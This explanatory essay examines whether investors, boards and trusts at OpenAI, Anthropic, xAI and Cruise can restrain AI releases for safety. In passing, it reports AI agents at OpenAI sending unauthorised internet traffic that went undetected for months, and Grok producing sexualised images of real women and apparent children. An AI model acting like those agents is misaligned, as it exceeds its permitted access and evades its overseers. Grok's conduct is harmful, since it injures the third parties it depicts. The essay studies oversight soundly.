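Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. OpenAI disbanded its two long-term safety teams in 2024, but there is no public evidence that investors asked it to.

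### Was safety the reason for the dismissal?

If the board dismissed Altman to prevent something dangerous, investors helped defeat a safety decision. If it had other reasons, they may only have fixed a badly handled change of leadership.

OpenAI's position is that the old board didn't dismiss Altman over safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the old board acted because trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, not out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it.

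Mowshowitz considers the review "mostly fake" and criticises OpenAI for never releasing a full report. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of directors who had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. However, Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of two of them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The former directors also described a loss of trust, but they connected it with oversight. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board. McCauley said the directors doubted they could believe what he told them when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Murati testified that he said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times'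 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected this description and told the jury he was honest and trustworthy.

One accusation was directly about safety. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. But Sutskever, whose memo covered the incident, said in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's account and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

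The two sides' accounts conflict less than they first appear to. There is little evidence that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous release. But a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether any release is safe, so a breakdown of trust can also be a safety problem.

In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury therefore never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

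Investors knew even less in November 2023 than the jury did later. Nadella testified that nobody ever gave him a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement, and he pressed for Altman's return without knowing whether the directors had found something dangerous. But the directors could have told him more. An investor who hears only that a chief executive had not been candid has little reason to accept the collapse of a $13 billion investment.

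Employees could support Altman's return out of concern for safety. According to a report republished by Sarkari Forms, Campbell signed the employees' letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, investors in Anthropic knew what the company was refusing to do and why. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on banning their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defence officials replied that the bans were unnecessary because such uses were already illegal.

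In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop the military and its suppliers from using Anthropic's models. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement included the same two limits.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The designation could cost far more. Hegseth said government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology throughout their business, though Anthropic disputed that he had this power. Business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $19 billion. Losing a tenth of that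 business would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

Investors tried to calm Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed it with Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, while the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of building relationships with them. But they told Anthropic that they supported it, and some thought Amodei couldn't give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

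Few of the large backers supported Anthropic in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, but it also provided the cloud service through which the Pentagon used Claude. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did write to express concern about the designation, without naming Anthropic.

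The investors' silence is hard to interpret, though, because one told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Hable's answer is unusual because he was prepared to accept a loss. The largest shareholders, who had much more influence than the other 270 or so investors, said the least in public.

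None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money unless Anthropic dropped its limits. Anthropic kept the limits and challenged the designation in court. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

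The dispute doesn't seem to have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money. It had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation shortly before the dispute, and its stock market listing in November raised a record sum. Its sales also kept growing, and in April it announced revenue running at more than $30 billion a year, according to Augment Pulse's *The New Yorker Just Made OpenAI's IPO Story More Complicated*.

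This dispute is the best public example of an AI company keeping a safety limit without losing its investors. But the limit turned out to be affordable, and it won Anthropic customers, with Claude becoming the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Investors might have pushed much harder if half of Anthropic's business customers had left. The dispute also doesn't show whether investors would accept a long delay to a release, because it was about how one customer could use a model.

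### Grok's sexualised images and xAI's $20 billion

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted altered pictures of real women, and some of its images appeared to show children. The victims did not own xAI, and many were not its customers.

On January 6, 2026, when the scandal was already in the news worldwide, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors included Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Nvidia. They had probably agreed to most of the deal before the scandal began, so they may not have known about the images when they committed. But Tesla, which Musk also runs, agreed on January 16 to invest about $2 billion in the same round, when it must have known about the scandal. None of the major investors seems to have criticised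 xAI publicly.

Governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another on January 14. At first, xAI only limited image generation on X to paying users. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still get some sexualised images.

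The public sequence of events suggests that xAI made the changes because of regulators and the threat of losing users in whole countries, though an investor may also have privately demanded them. Musk controlled xAI, so investors who objected could do little beyond refusing to give it more money, and investors had just given it $20 billion.

### General Motors and its robotaxis

General Motors is the clearest example of an owner making an AI company more cautious. GM owned most of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, so GM had much more control than most investors in frontier developers.

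On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

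Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and GM gave its general counsel a leading role at Cruise. In December, Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM reduced its spending on Cruise and, a year later, stopped funding robotaxis after investing more than $10 billion.

Before the crash, GM had encouraged Cruise to grow. Barra had told shareholders that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. San Francisco's fire chief had complained for months that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews, but Cruise continued to expand. GM intervened only after California, Cruise's most important market, had taken away its permits. When GM gave up on robotaxis, it cited the time and money they would need and the growing competition.

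GM still replaced managers, paid for an outside investigation and kept the cars off the road for months, which investors in a frontier developer might find difficult to do. An owner with enough control can make a company much more careful once a regulator has made carelessness expensive.

### Would anyone hear about quiet restraint?

In all these cases, investors behaved roughly as they would if they cared mainly about the value of their shares. Microsoft and Thrive wanted OpenAI's staff and chief executive back, Anthropic's backers wanted the government to stop threatening its sales, and GM cut its losses. But nearly any decision can look like an attempt to protect an investment, so these cases are weak evidence for that explanation. A better test would be an investor who pressed for an expensive delay before anyone had been hurt, but none of these cases includes one.

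Some investors may have asked AI companies to slow down without the public knowing. A fund partner who persuades a chief executive to test a model for another month has no reason to tell a journalist, and publicity could embarrass the company and lower the value of the fund's shares. Suppose investors quietly ask companies to slow down 20 times and openly fight with them over money 20 times. If journalists hear about one of the requests and ten of the fights, conflict will appear ten times as common as restraint, even though both happened equally often.

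Pressure to move faster is also often private. The public learned about Microsoft's revenue target years later, and only because Musk sued. The court documents are biased because Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his claims and had no reason to include any messages in which Microsoft urged caution. But Microsoft, as a defendant, could have produced such messages itself.

No major investor seems to have publicly demanded changes after OpenAI's security incident in July 2026. Investors may not have objected, or they may have kept their objections private to protect the company's value.

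## Can a board designed for safety hold out against the company's funders?

Some AI developers have given power over their boards to people whose job is to protect the public as well as the investors. OpenAI's nonprofit board had this power in 2023 and dismissed the chief executive, but it couldn't keep him out once investors and staff opposed the decision. OpenAI has since restructured, and Anthropic has created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Neither arrangement depends on investors' votes for its everyday powers, but neither is publicly known to have stopped a release.

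### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic gave an economic argument for its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it announced the trust in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't, and AI may affect the public more than most products do. Yet normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, even at a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder to hold directors to the company's public purpose.

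The trust holds Class T shares, which have no claim on profits but let it elect and remove most of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project, describes how this power would grow in stages, with the trust electing one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality.

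If these trustees oversaw the company with the hospital-hacking model, they would have to persuade the directors to stop the launch, or replace enough of them with people who would stop it. The new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. With the launch three weeks away, the trustees would need to hear about the test results early and have board candidates ready.

Anthropic's trust has sometimes been slower than that. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. For at least four months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

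### Who can overrule the trust?

Morley and colleagues describe a failsafe that originally let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. Anthropic's reason for the failsafe was that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) was still reporting in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

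The stock market listing greatly increased the founders' voting power. Their special share gives them a narrow majority, so outside shareholders can't win an ordinary vote if the founders stay united. The founders' votes also decide who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders could overrule the trust if employees, who have their own class of shares for certain votes, joined them. If so, the founders and employees are a greater threat to the trust's authority than the funders are.

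According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. Only about a third of the directors will face election each year, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company by then.

Outside shareholders would also find it hard to enforce the trust's terms in court. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. Before the listing, KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make 10% of the whole company worth $150 billion. The threshold excludes some shares, so the required stake would cost less than that, but only very large investors could meet it. Anyone who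 first bought shares at the listing can't qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but none of them represents the hospital's patients.

Until October 2026, outsiders couldn't check most of these rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque because it had great influence over the company under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its listing documents.

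### Who decides on a release at Anthropic?

The trust chooses directors, but executives make most decisions about releases. Before each release, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work.

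Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and how it should proceed. But Sharma points out that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk other developers already create.

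This exception covers the argument that a rival will release something similar anyway. If the hospital-hacking developer had the same policy, its chief executive would need two approvals to launch on those grounds. But a chief executive who argued that new filters had made the model safe might not need either. Executives who want to avoid a vote therefore have a reason to choose the safety argument, and someone else would have to notice if it was weak.

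Sharma wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release, and there should be consequences for bypassing the rules.

### What would a 90-day delay cost?

Funders without votes can still put pressure on a board if the company would lose their money by delaying a model. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%, which limits its formal power. Google's terms could matter more to a board considering a delay, because the company might need the postponed model to meet its targets.

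Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, staff pay, promises to customers and forecasts to investors, and which computing bills would continue during the delay. Ninety days is only a stress test to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis, because a board that can't afford a delay is unlikely to order one.

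A rough version of the test suggests that Anthropic could afford a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the quarter before. If revenue would have grown another 45% the next quarter and a delay stopped that growth, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales. It would also still owe interest on Broadcom's notes, which cover its chip rent and add 9% a year to the debt. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, 90 days of interest would come to roughly $0.9 billion. Even if it also lost all $30 billion from Google, the total would be under a third of the $131 billion it had on hand.

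This estimate leaves out customers who might switch to a rival for good, and Anthropic's computing commitments assume years of fast growth. Repeated delays would be much harder to afford than one. Still, a lack of cash would be a poor reason for Anthropic's board to refuse to delay a launch by three months.

The fictional developer could also survive the delay, but it would have nine months of cash left instead of twelve, so its next negotiation with funders would come sooner relative to the launch.

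### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. The foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California investigated the plan because they supervise charities, and they let it go ahead after OpenAI made them a series of promises.

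One of the promises is that, on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations.

Under another promise, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair can't be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive. If the hospital-hacking model belonged to OpenAI, this committee could block its release directly, while Anthropic's trust would have to work through Anthropic's directors.

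The committee's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised only that within a year at least two of them, including the committee's chair, would not. The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company, since its shares pay for its charitable work and were worth about $130 billion at the time. Anthropic's trustees have no equity in the company, so a delay wouldn't cost them or the trust anything.

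An attorney general can question OpenAI about an ignored commitment without owning shares or showing a financial loss, and OpenAI must give notice before making major changes to its governance. But OpenAI can ask to renegotiate. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. If the agreement were changed for that reason, investors would have weakened the safeguard simply by offering less for the shares.

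### When the founder has most of the votes

Founders can also keep control from investors without creating a separate body for safety. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. Each can choose the whole board. At Anthropic, the founders can't vote on the trust's seats.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times. The family that controls the newspaper has long elected most of its directors through a special class of shares, partly to protect its journalism from commercial pressure. The main difference is that the family owns part of the newspaper's business, while Anthropic's trustees have no ownership stake in Anthropic.

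Founder control makes safety depend more on one person's judgement. A founder with a majority of the votes can hold to a long safety delay despite impatient shareholders, but can also launch too soon, and investors and independent directors can do little to prevent it.

Anthropic's founders also have large shareholdings, so they would lose money if a delay reduced the company's value. ABC News reports that they have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. This commitment may weaken their financial motive, though they may still want as much money as possible to give away.

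### How many boards oversee AI risk?

Few developers describe anything like these arrangements in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on it. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board received safety reports and approved the policy but had no dedicated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

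Anthropic did better on having a second oversight body outside the board. It scored 75% for the trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the other ten companies scored zero. The version of Anthropic's policy that the study examined required executives to send the trust their decision and the supporting reports before they deployed a model, so the trust could learn about dangers without having to ask.

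The median score across the governance criteria was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42 of the United Arab Emirates at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. xAI scored 16% and Meta 15%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve by adopting practices already in use. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have used risk committees and internal audits for decades.

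Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. OpenAI's high score for board oversight rests on a written power to reverse executives' decisions, which is little evidence of how often directors would use it. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which would probably raise its score for board oversight. In October 2026, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

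### Has anyone used the power to stop a release?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way to tell a safeguard that works from one that exists only in writing. A company should name the person responsible for a decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also show that somebody has used the power to stop a model, or rehearsed doing so in front of independent observers. If neither has happened, the company should say so.

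Anthropic and OpenAI do well on the first half of this test. Anthropic's policy assigns release decisions to two officers, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's committee has a named chair. Dates are easy to find for both. But neither company seems to have published how many releases its board, committee or trust has challenged or changed, and no independently observed rehearsal is publicly known.

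Executives sometimes delay models themselves. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, saying that the company couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it in August. Nothing public suggests that directors ordered the delay, so it doesn't show that a board could impose one.

Boards may also have changed releases privately. A director might ask for two more weeks of testing, and the chief executive might agree without a vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count that as a success, so they care more about how many decisions changed than about how many models a company stopped. Frequent stops could be a bad sign if they meant staff kept bringing dangerous models to the board.

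A board's power to stop a company is only useful if the board learns of the danger in time. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's security incident, its engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic but didn't understand its importance. No one realised how serious it was until an audit in July. During those two months, even directors with full legal power to intervene would have had little reason to do so.

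Rosenbacke and colleagues also found that no frontier developer had described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI might disagree, since its committee belongs to a legally separate foundation. Whether the committee counts as outside the company depends on how independent the foundation is, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who pays the overseers and who can dismiss them. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic, as a first step, to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These evaluators could find and report problems, but so far they have no power to halt a release.

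The test's designers acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't prove their proposals would work. Even a company that had rehearsed a stop perfectly could refuse to stop when billions of dollars were at stake.

### What did the trust do when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Few promises a developer could make to the public would cost more money to keep, so the decision to drop this one is the closest there has been to a public test of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

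Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which published a long explanation, with other developers that weakened their policies without giving clear reasons. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer does little good if the others keep going. In its listing documents, according to Mowshowitz, the company similarly says that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

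Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes and consult the trust. The trustees don't seem to have objected publicly. They may have agreed with Anthropic's argument, which is reasonable, or won concessions in private. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. But Anthropic was able to remove a major safety commitment without visible resistance from the body it created to protect its mission.

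The trustees now have a regular chance to disagree in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of what the company says will be annual reports, ends with a commentary from the trust. If future commentaries recorded which decisions the trustees questioned and what happened next, they would supply some of the numbers that Rosenbacke and colleagues want.

### Would directors choose the public over profit?

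Critics doubt that legal power is enough. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from open Chinese models, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their safeguards. The few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance. Profit is much easier to measure than benefit to humanity, so directors can usually argue that a launch serves both.

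Tallarita discussed the same problem with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asking what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. His earlier research gives some reason for doubt. With Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, he examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity funds in American states where the law let directors consider employees and communities. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders and often for benefits for executives, but hardly ever for protections for anyone else.

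Those directors were allowed to protect outsiders, but shareholders still elected them. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are meant to fix that, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on public benefit status alone than against either company's full structure.

The choice of trustees then matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend. More recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* shortly before the listing. Bernanke and Stubbs may be better than an AI specialist at resisting a determined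 chief executive, but they would probably depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain what a test result means.

Anthropic (2026) replies that it chooses trustees for expertise across many fields, and that their independence from both managers and investors makes them a check on how it develops and deploys AI. It never expected them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the trustees would mainly be concerned with extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders look for catastrophic risks instead of putting the race to market first. It also wrote that it wasn't yet ready to recommend the trust as an example for other companies.

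## Do reputation and the stock market restrain AI companies?

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, but when the company went public it still needed banks to sell the shares, investors to buy them and accountants to check its books. Lawyers call such parties gatekeepers because they can prevent wrongdoing by refusing cooperation that a company needs. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed when the law should punish them for failing to refuse.

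Gatekeepers may refuse to take part in an offering even without a legal threat, because their own reputations are at stake. Investors who have never met the founders may trust an offering because a famous bank is selling it. The bank works for many companies, so its reputation is worth far more to it than one fee.

Suppose a bank would earn $50 million from selling an AI company's shares, but would lose $2 billion of future profit if people blamed it for a disaster. If the risk of a disaster is 5%, the bank loses $100 million on average and should refuse. But suppose there is only an 80% chance that anyone traces the disaster to the company, and then only a 50% chance that they blame the bank. The average loss falls to $40 million, and the bank should take the job.

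Reputation restrains a gatekeeper, such as a bank that sells a company's shares, only if its failure is visible and people blame it and take their business elsewhere. Kraakman adds that a gatekeeper is little use if the company can easily find another. Blame also weakens when many gatekeepers take part. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that 22 banks sold Anthropic's shares. If the company caused a disaster, none of the 22 would stand out much, while a bank that had refused to take part would certainly have lost its fee.

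Even the threat of a very large penalty may not restrain a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, so it had good reason to drop Enron rather than approve misleading accounts. But the partner in charge of the work depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Andersen approved the accounts and collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice.

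### Do investors lose business when their companies commit fraud?

Venture funds seem to suffer when a company they backed disgraces them. Tian, Udell and Yu (2016), in *Disciplining Delegated Monitors*, studied funds whose companies went public and then turned out to have committed fraud. The funds' own investors, other venture funds and the banks that handle listings then dealt with the funds differently, apparently because they now saw the funds as poor monitors.

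Yet *Venture Fraud* found that founders accused of fraud later started about as many venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused. The two findings are compatible because a fund has to persuade the same institutions of its good judgement every few years, while a founder only has to find one new fund that hopes for an enormous success. Some of those institutions may also have lost money in the fraud. Reputation may therefore make a fund more careful but do little to deter the chief executive whom the fund is supposed to supervise.

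The evidence on funds has limits. A badly run fund may be more likely both to miss a fraud and to lose business for other reasons. Blame is also much easier to assign for fraud at a listed company than for an attack on a hospital, because after a fraud the share price collapses and lawsuits name the people involved.

### Does it matter who gets hurt?

Studies of share prices suggest that reputation matters a great deal. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied how share prices reacted when British financial authorities announced penalties. On average, companies lost almost nine times as much market value as they had to pay. But these extra losses appeared only when a company had wronged its customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties.

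*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental rules lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. It found little sign that customers or suppliers had also stopped dealing with them.

The likely reason is that customers who have been cheated expect the company to cheat them again, while a polluter's customers still get the same product. The hospital's patients are also third parties. A company that pays to use the model to write software has no reason to think the software will get worse because attackers used the same model to attack a hospital.

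An AI developer may have more to fear from its staff, who are hard to replace and often care about the danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. These warnings came two months before Anthropic sold its shares.

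### A warning on the day Anthropic set its price

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They included Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics; Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner in computer science; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*.

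*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' three main accusations. They said Anthropic had warned about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

That evening, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Ehsan reports that investors had placed nearly $500 billion in orders, including about $400 billion from institutions.

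Many investors had probably placed their orders before they could have read the warning. It appeared only hours before Anthropic set the price, and the press was already reporting the size of the orders that afternoon. The listing therefore isn't evidence that investors read the warning and ignored it.

The accusations also contained little new information. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and its listing documents had been public for more than three weeks. Worried investors could already have lowered their offers or stayed away. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the company had kept its promise.

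A successful share sale is weak evidence about the investors who stayed away. Orders for Anthropic's shares came to about six times the value of those sold, so even if safety concerns had eliminated half the orders, the rest would have been worth about three times what the company needed. The real margin was smaller, because the orders weren't binding and fund managers ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them.

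Even if investors took the warning seriously, its effect on the price could have been too small to see. If it convinced them that the chance of an accident wiping out the company was one percentage point higher, an $83 share would lose about 83 cents. On the first day of trading, the price fell by more than $14 between the opening and the close. The main American share indexes also fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about the outlook for AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

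### Can a share price include the end of the world?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Even investors who agree with him have no financial reason to pay much less for the company's shares.

Suppose an investor is choosing between Anthropic shares and shares in a supermarket chain. If humanity survives, the first will be worth V and the second W. If it doesn't, both will be worth nothing. With a probability p of extinction, the investor should prefer Anthropic if:

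(1 − p)V > (1 − p)W

The term (1 − p) cancels from both sides, so the choice depends only on V and W. A very worried investor might spend the money now instead of saving it, but would have no reason to prefer the supermarket. This assumes that buying the shares doesn't change p. One fund's decision would hardly have changed p in November, because other investors wanted any shares the fund refused.

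A share price better reflects dangers that would ruin the company but leave everyone else's money intact, such as a ban on its main product or a huge lawsuit. Investors in Anthropic could have been well informed, fully believed the signatories' warning, and still paid $83.

### What investors objected to

Investors' own statements are a better guide to what worried them, and two investors talked about price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given the unknowns about competition and the size of the market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice, because there are often better times to buy a company's shares long after it lists.

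A few investors objected on safety grounds. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its plans until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also called for caution. Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plan to list (Eastmoney, 2026, *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度*), but neither their questions nor the investors' objections delayed the sale.

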